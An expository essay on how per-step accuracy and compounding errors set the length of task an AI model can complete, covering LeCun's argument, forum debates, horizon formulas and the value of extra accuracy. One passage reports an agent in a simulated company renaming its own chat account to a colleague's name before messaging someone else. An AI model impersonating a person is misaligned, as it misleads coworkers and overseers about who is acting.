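# How errors compound over long chains of reasoning, and how per-step accuracy sets the planning horizon

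## The claim that small accuracy gains buy long horizons

Errors compound when every step of a long task must be right. A person who gets 99% of sums right has about a 90% chance of getting ten in a row right, but only about a 37% chance of getting a hundred in a row right, because the chances for each sum multiply. If the person's accuracy rises to 99.9%, the chance of getting a hundred in a row right rises to 90%, and the number of sums they have an even chance of getting all right grows from about 69 to about 693.

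People arguing about artificial intelligence have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some think long chains of machine reasoning must fail because no machine is perfectly accurate, while others think a machine needs only a little more accuracy to complete much longer tasks. Both sides use the same formula and, mostly without dwelling on it, make the same assumptions about how errors behave.

### Steps, accuracy and horizon

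A *step* is one unit of a chain of reasoning or action that somebody can judge right or wrong. The analyst chooses its size, which affects both the number of steps and the accuracy per step. For example, adding up eleven numbers takes ten steps if each addition counts as a step, but one if only the total counts. A reasoner who gets 99% of the additions right gets about 90% of the totals right, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what counts as a step.

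*Per-step accuracy* (p) is the probability that a step is right, given that the chain is correct so far. The *per-step error rate* (ε) is 1 − p. A reasoner that gets one addition in a hundred wrong has p = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The *horizon* is the number of steps a reasoner can chain before the chance of full success falls below a threshold, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. At 99% accuracy, the horizon is about 69 steps.

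A language model writes a chain of reasoning one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. In each turn, the model writes an action, such as a search or a command, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model writes its next turn.

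### Long answers as doomed

The best-known pessimist is Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher at New York University who was also at Meta when he made the argument. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives its most-cited source as a position paper, LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). By March 2023 LeCun had a slide for it, headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", in a deck for a debate at New York University. (LLM stands for large language model, and "autoregressive" means that the model generates each token from the ones before it.)

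A later version of the slide, in LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), sets the argument out in full. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. A drawing beside the formula shows a large tree of all possible token sequences and, inside it, a small tree of correct ones. Each token is a fresh chance to step out of the small tree. LeCun's verdict is that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and the rest of the lecture proposes the redesign: a system that predicts abstract representations of the world and plans by searching for actions that meet an objective. In posts on Twitter that a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces, LeCun did concede that training can make e smaller. It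 could not, in his view, make the problem go away.

How much this should worry anyone depends on e, and the slide gives no value for it. Miranda calculates that the chance of a correct answer drops to one half at roughly 70 tokens if e is 1%, and at 700 if it is 0.1%. At the ratio LeCun uses elsewhere in the lecture, three words to four tokens, 70 tokens is about fifty words. Language models were already writing correct answers much longer than that in 2024, so e, in LeCun's sense, must have been far below 1% for those answers. If e were one in a million, the chance would not drop to one half until after more than half a million words. The formula guarantees eventual failure for any fixed e above zero, but only a measurement of e can show whether to expect that failure within a paragraph or after many books' worth of text.

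### Ten times further

The optimistic use of the same arithmetic appears in *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, a thread on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. The person who started the thread doubted that investment in making minds smarter would continue to yield returns much beyond the human level. One reason was the sequence of accuracies 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 93.75%. Each entry has half the error rate of the one before, which the asker counts as an equal advance of one bit, but the gain in percentage points keeps shrinking.

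A different measure, proposed in one answer, is how long a chain of reasoning one can complete while keeping the total risk of error under 10%. By that measure, according to the answer, going from 99% to 99.9% "lets you plan 10 times further ahead". That is about right, since a reasoner can chain 10 steps at 99% per step and 105 at 99.9% before the risk passes 10%. The answer's everyday example is that people presumably recognise chairs, pencils and doors with better than 99.9% accuracy, would make noticeable mistakes at 99%, and could hardly function at 90%.

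The *odds* of a right step are p/(1 − p), so 99% accuracy means odds of 99 to 1 and 99.9% means 999 to 1. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. A *nine* is a tenfold cut in the error rate, as from 99% to 99.9%, and it adds about 2.3 to the logit. The gain in that example is therefore only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, but it removes nine of every ten errors. The claim that small gains produce long horizons is surprising largely because of the word "small", which fits the change in percentage points but not the cut in errors. The disagreement in the thread is mostly over which scale to use.

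*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a defence of LeCun by a LessWrong user called Razied, who observed that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of a model's coherent output. By the same rule, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the output ten times as long. Razied and the optimist agree on this rule, but Razied is less impressed by it because, in Razied's view, halving the error rate would itself be an outstanding feat.

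Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made the optimistic reading a research claim about language models. They credit LeCun for the assumptions and note that people usually take the result as bad news about compounding errors, but they use it to derive a formula for the horizon as a function of per-step accuracy. They dispute the impression, drawn from shrinking yearly gains on short tests, that AI progress is slowing. By their formula, a horizon of 64 steps requires 98.9% accuracy, 128 steps require 99.5%, and 256 steps require 99.7%, so each doubling takes about half as many percentage points as the last. Accuracy could therefore level off on a chart while the horizon kept doubling at a regular pace. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that time horizons for software tasks were doubling every seven months, and Sinha and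 colleagues cite this as a real example of such growth.

The horizon grows hyperbolically with accuracy, roughly as one over the error rate. They say so later in the paper, but their abstract describes "exponential improvements" in task length from marginal gains in accuracy. The horizon grows exponentially over time only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, and nothing in the formula implies that it will.

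### Three premises

Miranda lists three assumptions behind (1 − e)ⁿ: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is repaired. The optimistic version depends on the same assumptions. Sinha and colleagues openly adopt them to simplify an illustrative calculation, then test experimentally how far real models depart from them.

Constant accuracy means that the thousandth step is no harder than the first. Engineers and statisticians would express this through the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task given no failure so far. Suppose that out of 100 chains, 80 are still unbroken after ten steps, and 4 of those 80 break at the eleventh. The hazard rate at that step is 4 in 80, or 5%. With constant accuracy, the hazard rate stays at ε throughout the chain. Razied's explanation of why language models fail contradicts this. According to Razied, a model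 learns from text that humans wrote, and each token it generates takes it a little further from such text. In a chess commentary, it may write that the queen was captured when it was not, treat that as true, and go on to make worse mistakes. If so, the hazard rate rises along the chain, and long outputs are correct less often than (1 − e)ⁿ predicts.

Independence means that a mistake at one step carries no information about mistakes at others. It fails whenever some tasks are hard all the way through and others easy, since errors then cluster in the hard ones. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might instead correct itself or gravitate towards the truth. Sinha and colleagues count a step as right if the update from the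 previous state is right, even when that state was already wrong, whereas p as defined above is the accuracy only of chains still on track. The two accuracies are equal if errors are independent but can differ if errors are linked. When they differ, p is the one to multiply step by step to get the chance of an unbroken chain.

On both sides of the dispute, the quickest objections were to the premise that errors are fatal. One commenter replied to the optimistic answer on LessWrong that a person who picks up the wrong object from a desk can put it down and take the right one. A commenter on *Contra LeCun* made the same point about language models. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it sometimes identifies a wrong result and revises it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

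LeCun's wording offers a partial defence of the formula. If e is the chance of leaving the tree of correct answers altogether, then errors are fatal by definition, because a slip that the model can still correct has not left the tree. But e is then the rate of mistakes that the model will never recover from, which may be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes, which one could count. It may also change with the length of the answer, so the argument now depends on e being constant.

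When pressed on this point, Razied fell back on a version of the argument that doesn't depend on mistakes. Text from a model differs statistically from human text, so the probability that a human could have written it shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens, and the model ends up working from text unlike anything it learned from. *Contra LeCun* replies that almost any two random processes diverge this way over a long enough sequence, and that a new person can make sense without reliving somebody else's life word for word. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since unlikely text can still be correct and an argument about accuracy has to count wrong answers.

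### What the horizon is worth and what accuracy costs

The arithmetic shows only how far a given gain in accuracy extends the horizon. People who cite it often want to know how valuable a longer horizon is, or how hard the extra accuracy is to achieve.

The value of raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% depends on the task. On ten-step tasks, it raises the success rate from 90% to 99%, a modest gain. On thousand-step tasks, it raises the success rate from about one in 23,000 to 37%, enough to make a useless worker worth hiring for some jobs. On ten-thousand-step tasks, a reasoner with either accuracy fails almost every time. Sinha and colleagues note that employers often pay people for their time, so an agent that can do longer tasks may be worth more. But a firm whose work consists of short jobs that a person checks anyway gains little from the longer horizon.

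The LessWrong question asked how intelligence responds to investment, whether of computing power, human labour or money. The answer about planning ten times further relates accuracy to horizon, but it doesn't cover how much investment a gain in accuracy requires. Some invented prices show why this matters. If each further nine of accuracy (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) cost the same fixed sum, the horizon would grow exponentially with spending. If each nine multiplied the total cost by ten, the horizon would grow in proportion to spending. If each nine multiplied the total cost by a hundred, spending a hundred times more would make the horizon only ten times longer, so returns would diminish even though the tenfold rule still held.

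## The arithmetic when steps are independent and any error is fatal

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the birth date of the lead actor in a film directed by the author of *Dune*. To answer it from a set of documents, a model has to find the author, then the film, then the actor, then the date. An error at any of the four steps makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is therefore the product of each step's chance of being right, given that all the earlier steps were right. If those chances were 99%, 95%, 98% and 99%, the model would answer correctly 91% of the time.

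If each of these chances equals the same per-step accuracy p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

P(success) = pⁿ = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Independence matters when estimating the per-step accuracy p. A tester who measures accuracy on isolated steps and then computes pⁿ assumes that a step following a long run of correct steps is as likely to be correct as the same step on its own.

For short chains, the chance of failure is close to nε. Ten steps with a 1% error rate fail 9.6% of the time, close to the estimate of 10%. The estimate becomes inaccurate as nε approaches 1. For a hundred steps at the same error rate, it gives a 100% chance of failure, but the true figure is 63%. The better approximation for the success rate is e^(−nε), and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this is never smaller than the exact value. For the same hundred steps, it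 gives 36.8%, and the exact value is 36.6%.

The product nε is the average number of errors a reasoner would make if it continued through all n steps even after a mistake. When ε is small, the success rate depends almost entirely on this product. For example, chains of 100 steps with an error rate of 1 in 100, 1,000 steps at 1 in 1,000, and 1,000,000 steps at 1 in 1,000,000 all succeed about 37% of the time.

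### The horizon formula

To find the horizon, set the success rate after H steps equal to the required success rate s, so that pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

This is Proposition 1 in the paper by Sinha and colleagues, who round H up to a whole step. At 99% per-step accuracy and s = 50%, H is 68.97, which rounds up to 69. The chance of having made no errors is 50.5% after 68 steps and just under 50% after 69.

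| Per-step accuracy | Odds | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 99 | 69 | 10.5 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

The 90% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon in every row, because the ratio between them, ln(0.9)/ln(0.5), doesn't depend on p. A stricter success requirement therefore shortens the horizon by the same factor for reasoners of any per-step accuracy.

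In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, uses the same ratio to compare the lengths of task that an AI agent can manage at different success rates. According to Ord, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the length to about a third, requiring 90% cuts it to about a seventh, and requiring 99% cuts it to about a seventieth. Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% at the same task length therefore takes nearly two more nines of per-step accuracy.

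### Hyperbolic in accuracy, exponential in the logit

The horizon has a simpler form in terms of the per-step odds, o = p/(1 − p). Since 1/p = 1 + 1/o, the formula becomes

H = ln(1/s) / ln(1 + 1/o).

When o is large, ln(1 + 1/o) is close to 1/o − 1/(2o²), and the reciprocal of that is close to o + 1/2. So

H ≈ ln(1/s) × (odds + 1/2).

For s = 50%, ln(1/s) is 0.693. At 90% accuracy the odds are 9, and 0.693 × (9 + 0.5) is 6.58, which matches the exact horizon to two decimal places. Even at 50% accuracy, where the odds are 1, the approximation gives 1.04 steps and the exact answer is 1. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a rougher version, ln(1/s)/ε, which is nearly the same when errors are rare.

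The odds of a step being right equal the average number of right steps before the first wrong one. At 99% accuracy, that average is 99. The 50% horizon is the median, which is lower, at 69, because a few very long runs pull up the average.

The horizon is thus nearly proportional to the odds, so its graph against accuracy is close to a hyperbola. The odds are e raised to the logit, so the horizon grows exponentially with the logit. Adding 0.69 to the logit doubles the odds and, at high accuracy, very nearly doubles the horizon.

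The word "exponential" in the abstract of Sinha and colleagues therefore fits growth with the logit but not growth with accuracy itself. Exponential growth would multiply the horizon by the same factor for every percentage point of accuracy. The horizon instead grows hyperbolically, which is steeper. Going from 90% to 91% lengthens the 50% horizon by 12%, from 6.6 steps to 7.3, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it, from 34 steps to 69. At 100% the horizon becomes infinite, which no exponential curve does at a finite accuracy.

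Their appendix gives the slope of the 50% horizon as about 0.693/(1 − p)² when per-step accuracy p is near 100%. When the error rate is ten times lower, the same small gain in accuracy therefore adds about a hundred times as many steps. An extra tenth of a percentage point of accuracy adds 0.07 steps to the horizon at 90% accuracy and 7.7 steps at 99%.

If per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, the success rate on an n-step task rises by a factor of (0.999/0.99)ⁿ, which grows exponentially with n. The factor is about 1.1 for ten steps, 2.5 for a hundred and 8,500 for a thousand. But the factor is a poor guide to usefulness. For ten thousand steps it is about 10³⁹, yet the more accurate reasoner still succeeds only about once in 22,000 attempts.

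The formula also runs backwards, from a desired horizon to the accuracy it requires. Suppose the 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles t times, so that H = 2ᵗ. Substituting this into pᴴ = 1/2 gives the result of Sinha and colleagues,

p = 2^(−1/2ᵗ).

| 50% horizon | Accuracy required | Gain in percentage points | Gain in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 | 0.88 |
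| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 | 0.70 |

The gains in percentage points keep shrinking, but the gains in logit settle at 0.69. The same progress would therefore flatten out on a chart of accuracy and look like a straight line on a chart of the logit, although both charts contain the same information.

### Tasks of a fixed length

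Many tasks don't get longer when the worker improves. A tax return has a certain number of lines, and someone who could fill in one ten times as long without a mistake has no use for the extra capacity. For such a task, only the success rate at its own length matters, and that can't exceed 100%.

| Per-step error rate | Success on a 1,000-step task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 69 |
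| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 6,931 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 69,314 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 693,147 |

Each row adds a nine to the per-step accuracy, which multiplies the horizon by ten. On the thousand-step task, these successive nines raise the probability of success by 37 percentage points, then 54, then less than 9, then less than 1. Nearly all the improvement comes while the per-step error rate falls from about 10/n to about 0.1/n, where n is the number of steps.

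For small error rates, the rise is steepest at ε = 1/n, where the reasoner would make one error per attempt on average. Halving the error rate from 1.4 to 0.7 in a thousand raises success on this task from about 25% to about 50%. If the rate is halved from 20 to 10 in a thousand, the reasoner still fails almost every time, and halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 in a thousand adds less than five points. A series of models whose errors fall steadily can therefore seem to gain an ability suddenly.

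The error rate at which the success rate jumps depends on the length of the task. It is about 10% for ten steps and about 0.01% for ten thousand. A model can therefore saturate a test of ten-step problems when it has hardly begun to improve on ten-thousand-step ones.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours of work and wants each stretch to be correct. The other wants the agent to take on the longest task it can complete at a tolerable failure rate. Better models help both, but the first engineer gains less and less as the success rate nears 100%, while the second keeps gaining.

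They then derive both experiences from one trend. If the error rate per token falls as a power of training compute, success on a question of fixed length follows a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The horizon grows as a power law, which has no ceiling.

In a worked example based on METR's data, Fogelson and colleagues compare the leading models with imaginary low-budget ones that follow the same trend more slowly. The leaders' advantage in time horizon keeps growing, but their advantage in success rate on tasks of a fixed length can grow for a while and then disappear. They present these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. Whatever the data, if two models both keep improving towards a score's upper limit, their scores must eventually converge, even if the models still differ in ability.

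### What counts as a step

All these figures count steps, but there is no standard definition of a step. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats step size as a design choice, ranging from a single token to a whole segment of text. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to stop models from reasoning longer than they need to, reports that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. Some researchers divide a model's reasoning into tokens, some into sentences or paragraphs, and some ask another model to divide it.

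When steps are independent and any error is fatal, the choice of step size doesn't affect a task's chance of success. If a task has a thousand small steps, each with 99.9% accuracy, grouping them in tens gives a hundred steps with 99.0% accuracy, and grouping them in hundreds gives ten steps with 90.5% accuracy. The chance of completing the task is 36.8% in every case. The 50% horizon is 693 small steps, 69 medium ones or 6.9 large ones, which are all the same amount of work.

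Grouping steps into blocks changes how large an improvement looks. Cutting the error rate on small steps from 1% to 0.1% is a tenfold reduction. For blocks of a hundred such steps, the error rate falls from 63% to 9.5%, a less than sevenfold reduction. The horizon, measured in work, grows tenfold however the steps are grouped.

The quantity that survives regrouping is −ln(p), because logarithms turn multiplication into addition: for a block of a hundred steps, it is exactly a hundred times as large as for one step. Dividing it by the amount of work in a step gives a rate, λ, that is the same whatever size of step the analyst picks. Then

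P(success) = e^(−λ × work), and the horizon in units of work is ln(1/s)/λ.

When errors are rare, λ is approximately the error rate per unit of work. If a step takes five minutes and goes wrong 1% of the time, λ is about 0.2% per minute and the 50% horizon is about five and three-quarter hours. Dividing the same work into half-hour steps gives an error rate of about 6% per step and the same horizon in hours.

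This only moves the difficulty to measuring work, and the number of actions an agent takes is a bad measure of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its last 81 turns waiting for an answer. It took 98 actions, and only two of them changed anything outside the agent. If the wrong message counts as the one fatal error, the error rate is about 1% per action. Had the agent given up after ten turns of waiting, the same mistake would have given a rate of nearly 4%. Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the length of a run is partly a result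 of the errors in it.

Ord avoids this problem by measuring a task by the time a human would need for it, and assumes a constant chance of failure in each minute of that time. A 60-minute task is then as risky as any series of shorter tasks that adds up to 60 minutes, such as six 10-minute tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and halving the failure rate doubles the horizon for every required success rate. The constant rate remains the natural baseline, although *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that Ord has since given it up as a description of AI agents.

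Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested this baseline on 3,840 attempts by AI models at fifty problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve partly by programming. They measured each problem's length as an average of its five fastest human solving times. For each model, they sorted the attempted problems into six groups by length and fitted a curve on which success decays exponentially from 100% at length zero. Across 22 model versions, the median R² was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The half-lives ranged from 0.12 to 4.07 hours.

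That is a good fit for a curve with one adjustable number, though six points can't rule out many other shapes. Holmes and Schmitt also had to drop any group in which a model solved nothing, since zero has no logarithm, and this could hide places where success fell faster than the curve predicts. They call the result encouraging but not decisive, partly because these problems often depend on finding a single mathematical idea, after which little can go wrong, so they are not much like a long chain of similar steps.

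Regrouping steps doesn't change the calculated chance of success, but it can change how well the reasoner does. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total of numbers, and varied how many additions the model did per turn while keeping the total number of additions fixed. Qwen3 32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma3 12B did best with very small or very large turns and badly in between. An error rate per addition measured at one addition per turn may therefore be wrong at ten per turn, even for the same model and sums.

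## Whether returns follow the logit or the probability

Each further nine of per-step accuracy makes the horizon about ten times longer, but the longer horizon may be worth a great deal or almost nothing. The value of accuracy could grow in three simple ways. If returns are linear in probability, every percentage point is worth the same, so going from 99% to 99.9% is worth a tenth as much as going from 90% to 99%. If returns are linear in the logit, the two gains are worth about the same. If returns are proportional to the odds, the gain from 99% to 99.9% is worth ten times as much.

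LessWrong users have argued at length over whether returns follow the logit or the probability. Those who see diminishing returns are usually thinking of a single prediction, while those who disagree are thinking of either a long chain of predictions or predictions that nobody could make before.

### An insurer's profit

LessWrong user DragonGod, who expects the returns to intelligence to diminish sharply, worked through an insurance example. A policy pays $1,000,000 if some event happens, and the customer will pay at most $100,000 for it. An insurer who is 90% sure the event won't happen expects to pay out $100,000 and make no profit. An insurer who is rightly 99% sure expects to pay out $10,000 and keep the other $90,000.

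| Confidence that there will be no claim | Expected payout | Expected profit | Gain from the latest nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $0 | – |
| 99% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $99,900 | $900 |

The expected profit per policy is $100,000 minus $1,000,000 × ε, where ε is the chance of a claim. Each percentage point cut from ε adds $10,000, and each additional nine of confidence adds less than the one before only because it contains fewer percentage points. Perfect foresight would earn only $10,000 more per policy than 99% confidence.

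These are profits per accepted customer. If one customer in ten is going to claim, no insurer can rightly be 99% sure of each customer that they won't. Better prediction lets an insurer pick out the customers who are unlikely to claim and turn the others away.

DragonGod found the same pattern in other kinds of bets and challenged the other side to name a use of accuracy where raising it from 99% to 99.99% is worth as much as raising it from 99.99% to 99.9999%.

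A small change to the insurance example produces rising returns. Suppose that a single claim would bankrupt the insurer, that claims are independent, and that the owners will accept a 10% risk of bankruptcy. They can then sell 10 policies at 99% confidence, 105 at 99.9% and about 1,050 at 99.99%. If each policy brings in $100,000, the premiums total $1 million, $10.5 million and about $105 million. The predictions are the same as before, but the policies now form a chain that one error breaks, and the insurer can profit from a longer chain as long as there are more customers to sell to.

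### Chains, and mistakes that cost little

The reply about planning ten times further, in *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, concludes that returns "don't diminish at all". If a hundred-step plan is worth ten times as much as a ten-step plan, returns actually increase, because each additional nine of per-step accuracy is worth ten times as much as the last. But the reply gives no reason to think that value is proportional to length. A firm may gain little from planning a thousand days ahead instead of a hundred, especially if it would revise the plan every month anyway.

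Another participant doubted that people recognise everyday objects as accurately as the reply supposed, and pointed out that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were wrong. That is weak evidence about chairs and doors, because many ImageNet categories are much harder to tell apart. The participant's stronger objection was that most everyday mistakes are easy to undo. This person had been clumsy when younger and often spilled drinks, but had functioned perfectly well in society.

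Suppose a job takes 1,000 actions, and each mistake takes five extra actions to fix. At 99% accuracy, the worker makes about ten mistakes and needs 5% more actions than a perfect worker. At 99.9% the excess is 0.5%, and at 99.99% it is 0.05%. Returns are close to linear in probability here, even though the job is long. Extra nines of accuracy are valuable on a long task only if a mistake spoils much more than the step it occurs in.

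### Adding up the value of tasks of every length

When mistakes are fatal, the returns to accuracy depend on how much of the value in the world lies in long tasks. Let w(n) be the combined value of all tasks that take n steps. A reasoner with per-step accuracy p completes a fraction pⁿ of them, so the total value it produces is

V = w(1)p + w(2)p² + w(3)p³ + …

The calculation assumes that steps are independent, that unfinished work is worthless and that failed attempts cost nothing. The three distributions of value below are invented for illustration.

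If w(n) is 1 at every length, the sum is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals the odds, p/(1 − p). If w(n) is 1/n, the sum is ln(1/ε), which is nearly the same as the logit when errors are rare. If w(n) is 1/n², the sum can't exceed π²/6, or about 1.645, however accurate the reasoner becomes.

| Per-step accuracy | Total if value is the same at every length | Total if value falls as 1/n | Total if value falls as 1/n² |
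|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.30 | 1.300 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.61 | 1.589 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 | 1.637 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 9.21 | 1.644 |

Each extra nine of per-step accuracy brings tasks about ten times as long within reach, so its value depends on how much those longer tasks are worth. If a task's value falls as 1/n, where n is its number of steps, tasks of 100 to 1,000 steps are worth about as much in total as tasks of 10 to 100 steps, and each nine adds the same value, 2.3. This is the case DragonGod asked for. If tasks of every length have the same value, the longer group is worth ten times as much as the shorter one. If value falls as 1/n², the longer group is worth about a tenth as much.

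In the 1/n² case, returns are nearly linear in probability. A percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.032 on average between 90% and 99%, and 0.054 between 99% and 99.9%. If value falls faster, such as 1/n³, the value of a percentage point approaches a constant as accuracy approaches 100%. Distributions between these cases give intermediate results. If value falls as 1/√n, for example, each additional nine of accuracy multiplies the total value by a little over three.

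The weight w(n) is the number of tasks of n steps multiplied by the value of each. If employers pay by the step, each task's value is proportional to n, so total value is the same at every length when the number of tasks falls as 1/n. If the number falls as 1/n², total value falls as 1/n and returns follow the logit. Each additional nine of per-step accuracy can therefore be worth as much as the last, even when long tasks are rare.

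Real tasks do not come in unlimited lengths. If a task is worth one unit at every length up to 1,000 steps and nothing beyond that, the total expected value is 9 at 90% per-step accuracy, 99 at 99%, 632 at 99.9%, 952 at 99.99% and 995 at 99.999%. Returns are proportional to the odds at first and become linear in the probability as accuracy approaches 100%. Two people who disagree about the value of another nine of accuracy may therefore disagree only about where today's systems are on the same curve.

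The assumption that failures do no harm also matters, because under it, a task that succeeds half the time is worth half as much as one that always succeeds. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task essentially useless, because the chance of completing a chain of three such tasks is only 12.5%. At the 80% success rate that Kirgis prefers to look at, it is 51%.

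Suppose a failure loses four times as much as a success gains. A task is then worth attempting only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. If tasks of every length have the same value, the total value falls to about a tenth of what it was, but each added nine of per-step accuracy still multiplies it by about ten. If value falls as 1/n, each nine still adds about 2.3. The larger losses make the reasoner less useful at any given accuracy, but they don't change whether its returns follow the logit or the probability.

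### Questions that used to be out of reach

Several people on LessWrong thought DragonGod was looking at the wrong predictions. One of them argued that a much smarter agent would find new bets, on questions where it used to guess and can now be nearly certain, rather than use its intelligence to earn slightly more from bets it was already winning.

Another participant put this in terms of *item response theory*, which test designers use to relate people's ability to their chance of answering each question correctly. That chance rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases, and the rise comes later for harder questions. An increase in ability that raises accuracy on one question from 99.9% to 99.99% might raise accuracy on a harder one from 0.1% to 10%.

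In the simplest version of the theory, a gain in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. The table shows the effect of multiplying the odds by ten, which at high accuracy is roughly the same as adding a nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%.

| Chance of a right answer before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
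| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from questions in the middle of the range. Going from 0.1% to 10%, the forum example, takes about two nines of improvement, and going from 1% to 99% takes about four. So the move from 1% to 99%, which one participant considered the main source of value, is large partly because it requires a large gain in ability.

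Whether returns diminish now depends on the supply of harder questions. Suppose there are ten equally valuable questions for every unit of difficulty on the logit scale, extending far beyond the reasoner's ability. Each nine then adds about 23 right answers, and returns are linear in the logit. Each further nine adds less if questions become scarcer or less valuable as difficulty rises, and more if the opposite happens. The mathematics is much the same as for tasks of different lengths, with difficulty in place of the logarithm of length.

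The participant who stressed the move from 1% to 99% believed that far more things are at the low end of predictability than at the high end. That is plausible, but the number of such things is little guide to their value. Many may be worthless, and others may be so difficult that a few more nines of accuracy would leave the chance of success near zero. Some, such as the weather on a given day next year, may stay unpredictable no matter how good the predictor is.

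DragonGod's own answer was that better prediction in one domain need not bring better prediction in another. Some evidence suggests that it does for AI models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number summarises their scores fairly well. But Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and that the pattern would be weaker with different tests. Success also rises more steeply with ability on some benchmarks than on others, so a gain of one nine on one test may correspond to a larger or smaller gain on another.

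### Choosing a scale

Whether returns follow the logit or the probability depends on how much value lies in tasks longer or harder than the reasoner can now manage, and on how much harm an error does. Lewis argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. For example, an aircraft's autopilot that is right 99% of the time is about as useless as one that is right 90% of the time, and only the last fraction of a percent matters. In scientific research, by contrast, any success rate above zero could transform the world, and raising it further is a bonus.

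The two cases differ mainly in how much harm a failure does. A crash destroys far more than a safe flight earns, whereas a failed research project may waste only some time and computing power. Suppose a discovery takes a thousand correct steps. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to about 1 in 150, and yields roughly 150 times as many discoveries from the same number of attempts. For an autopilot that had to make a thousand correct decisions per flight, the two success rates would be equally unacceptable.

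Measuring progress in more meaningful units than test scores may not settle the matter, because those units can grow at different rates. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends measures that estimate real quantities, such as the number of steps ahead that agents can reliably plan and the profits that agents make. These are better than the percentage of an arbitrary set of problems. But in DragonGod's insurance example, each additional nine adds only a tenth as much profit as the previous one, even though each nine makes a reliable plan ten times longer.

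Time horizons raise the same difficulty. METR's 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability is proportional to the time horizon, the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was greater than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the logarithm of the time horizon may be closer to what people mean by capability. On that scale, the advance was about 1.3 doublings.

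The claim sounds implausible if it is about intelligence, but it could be true of the models' usefulness to a customer whose jobs all take ten hours.

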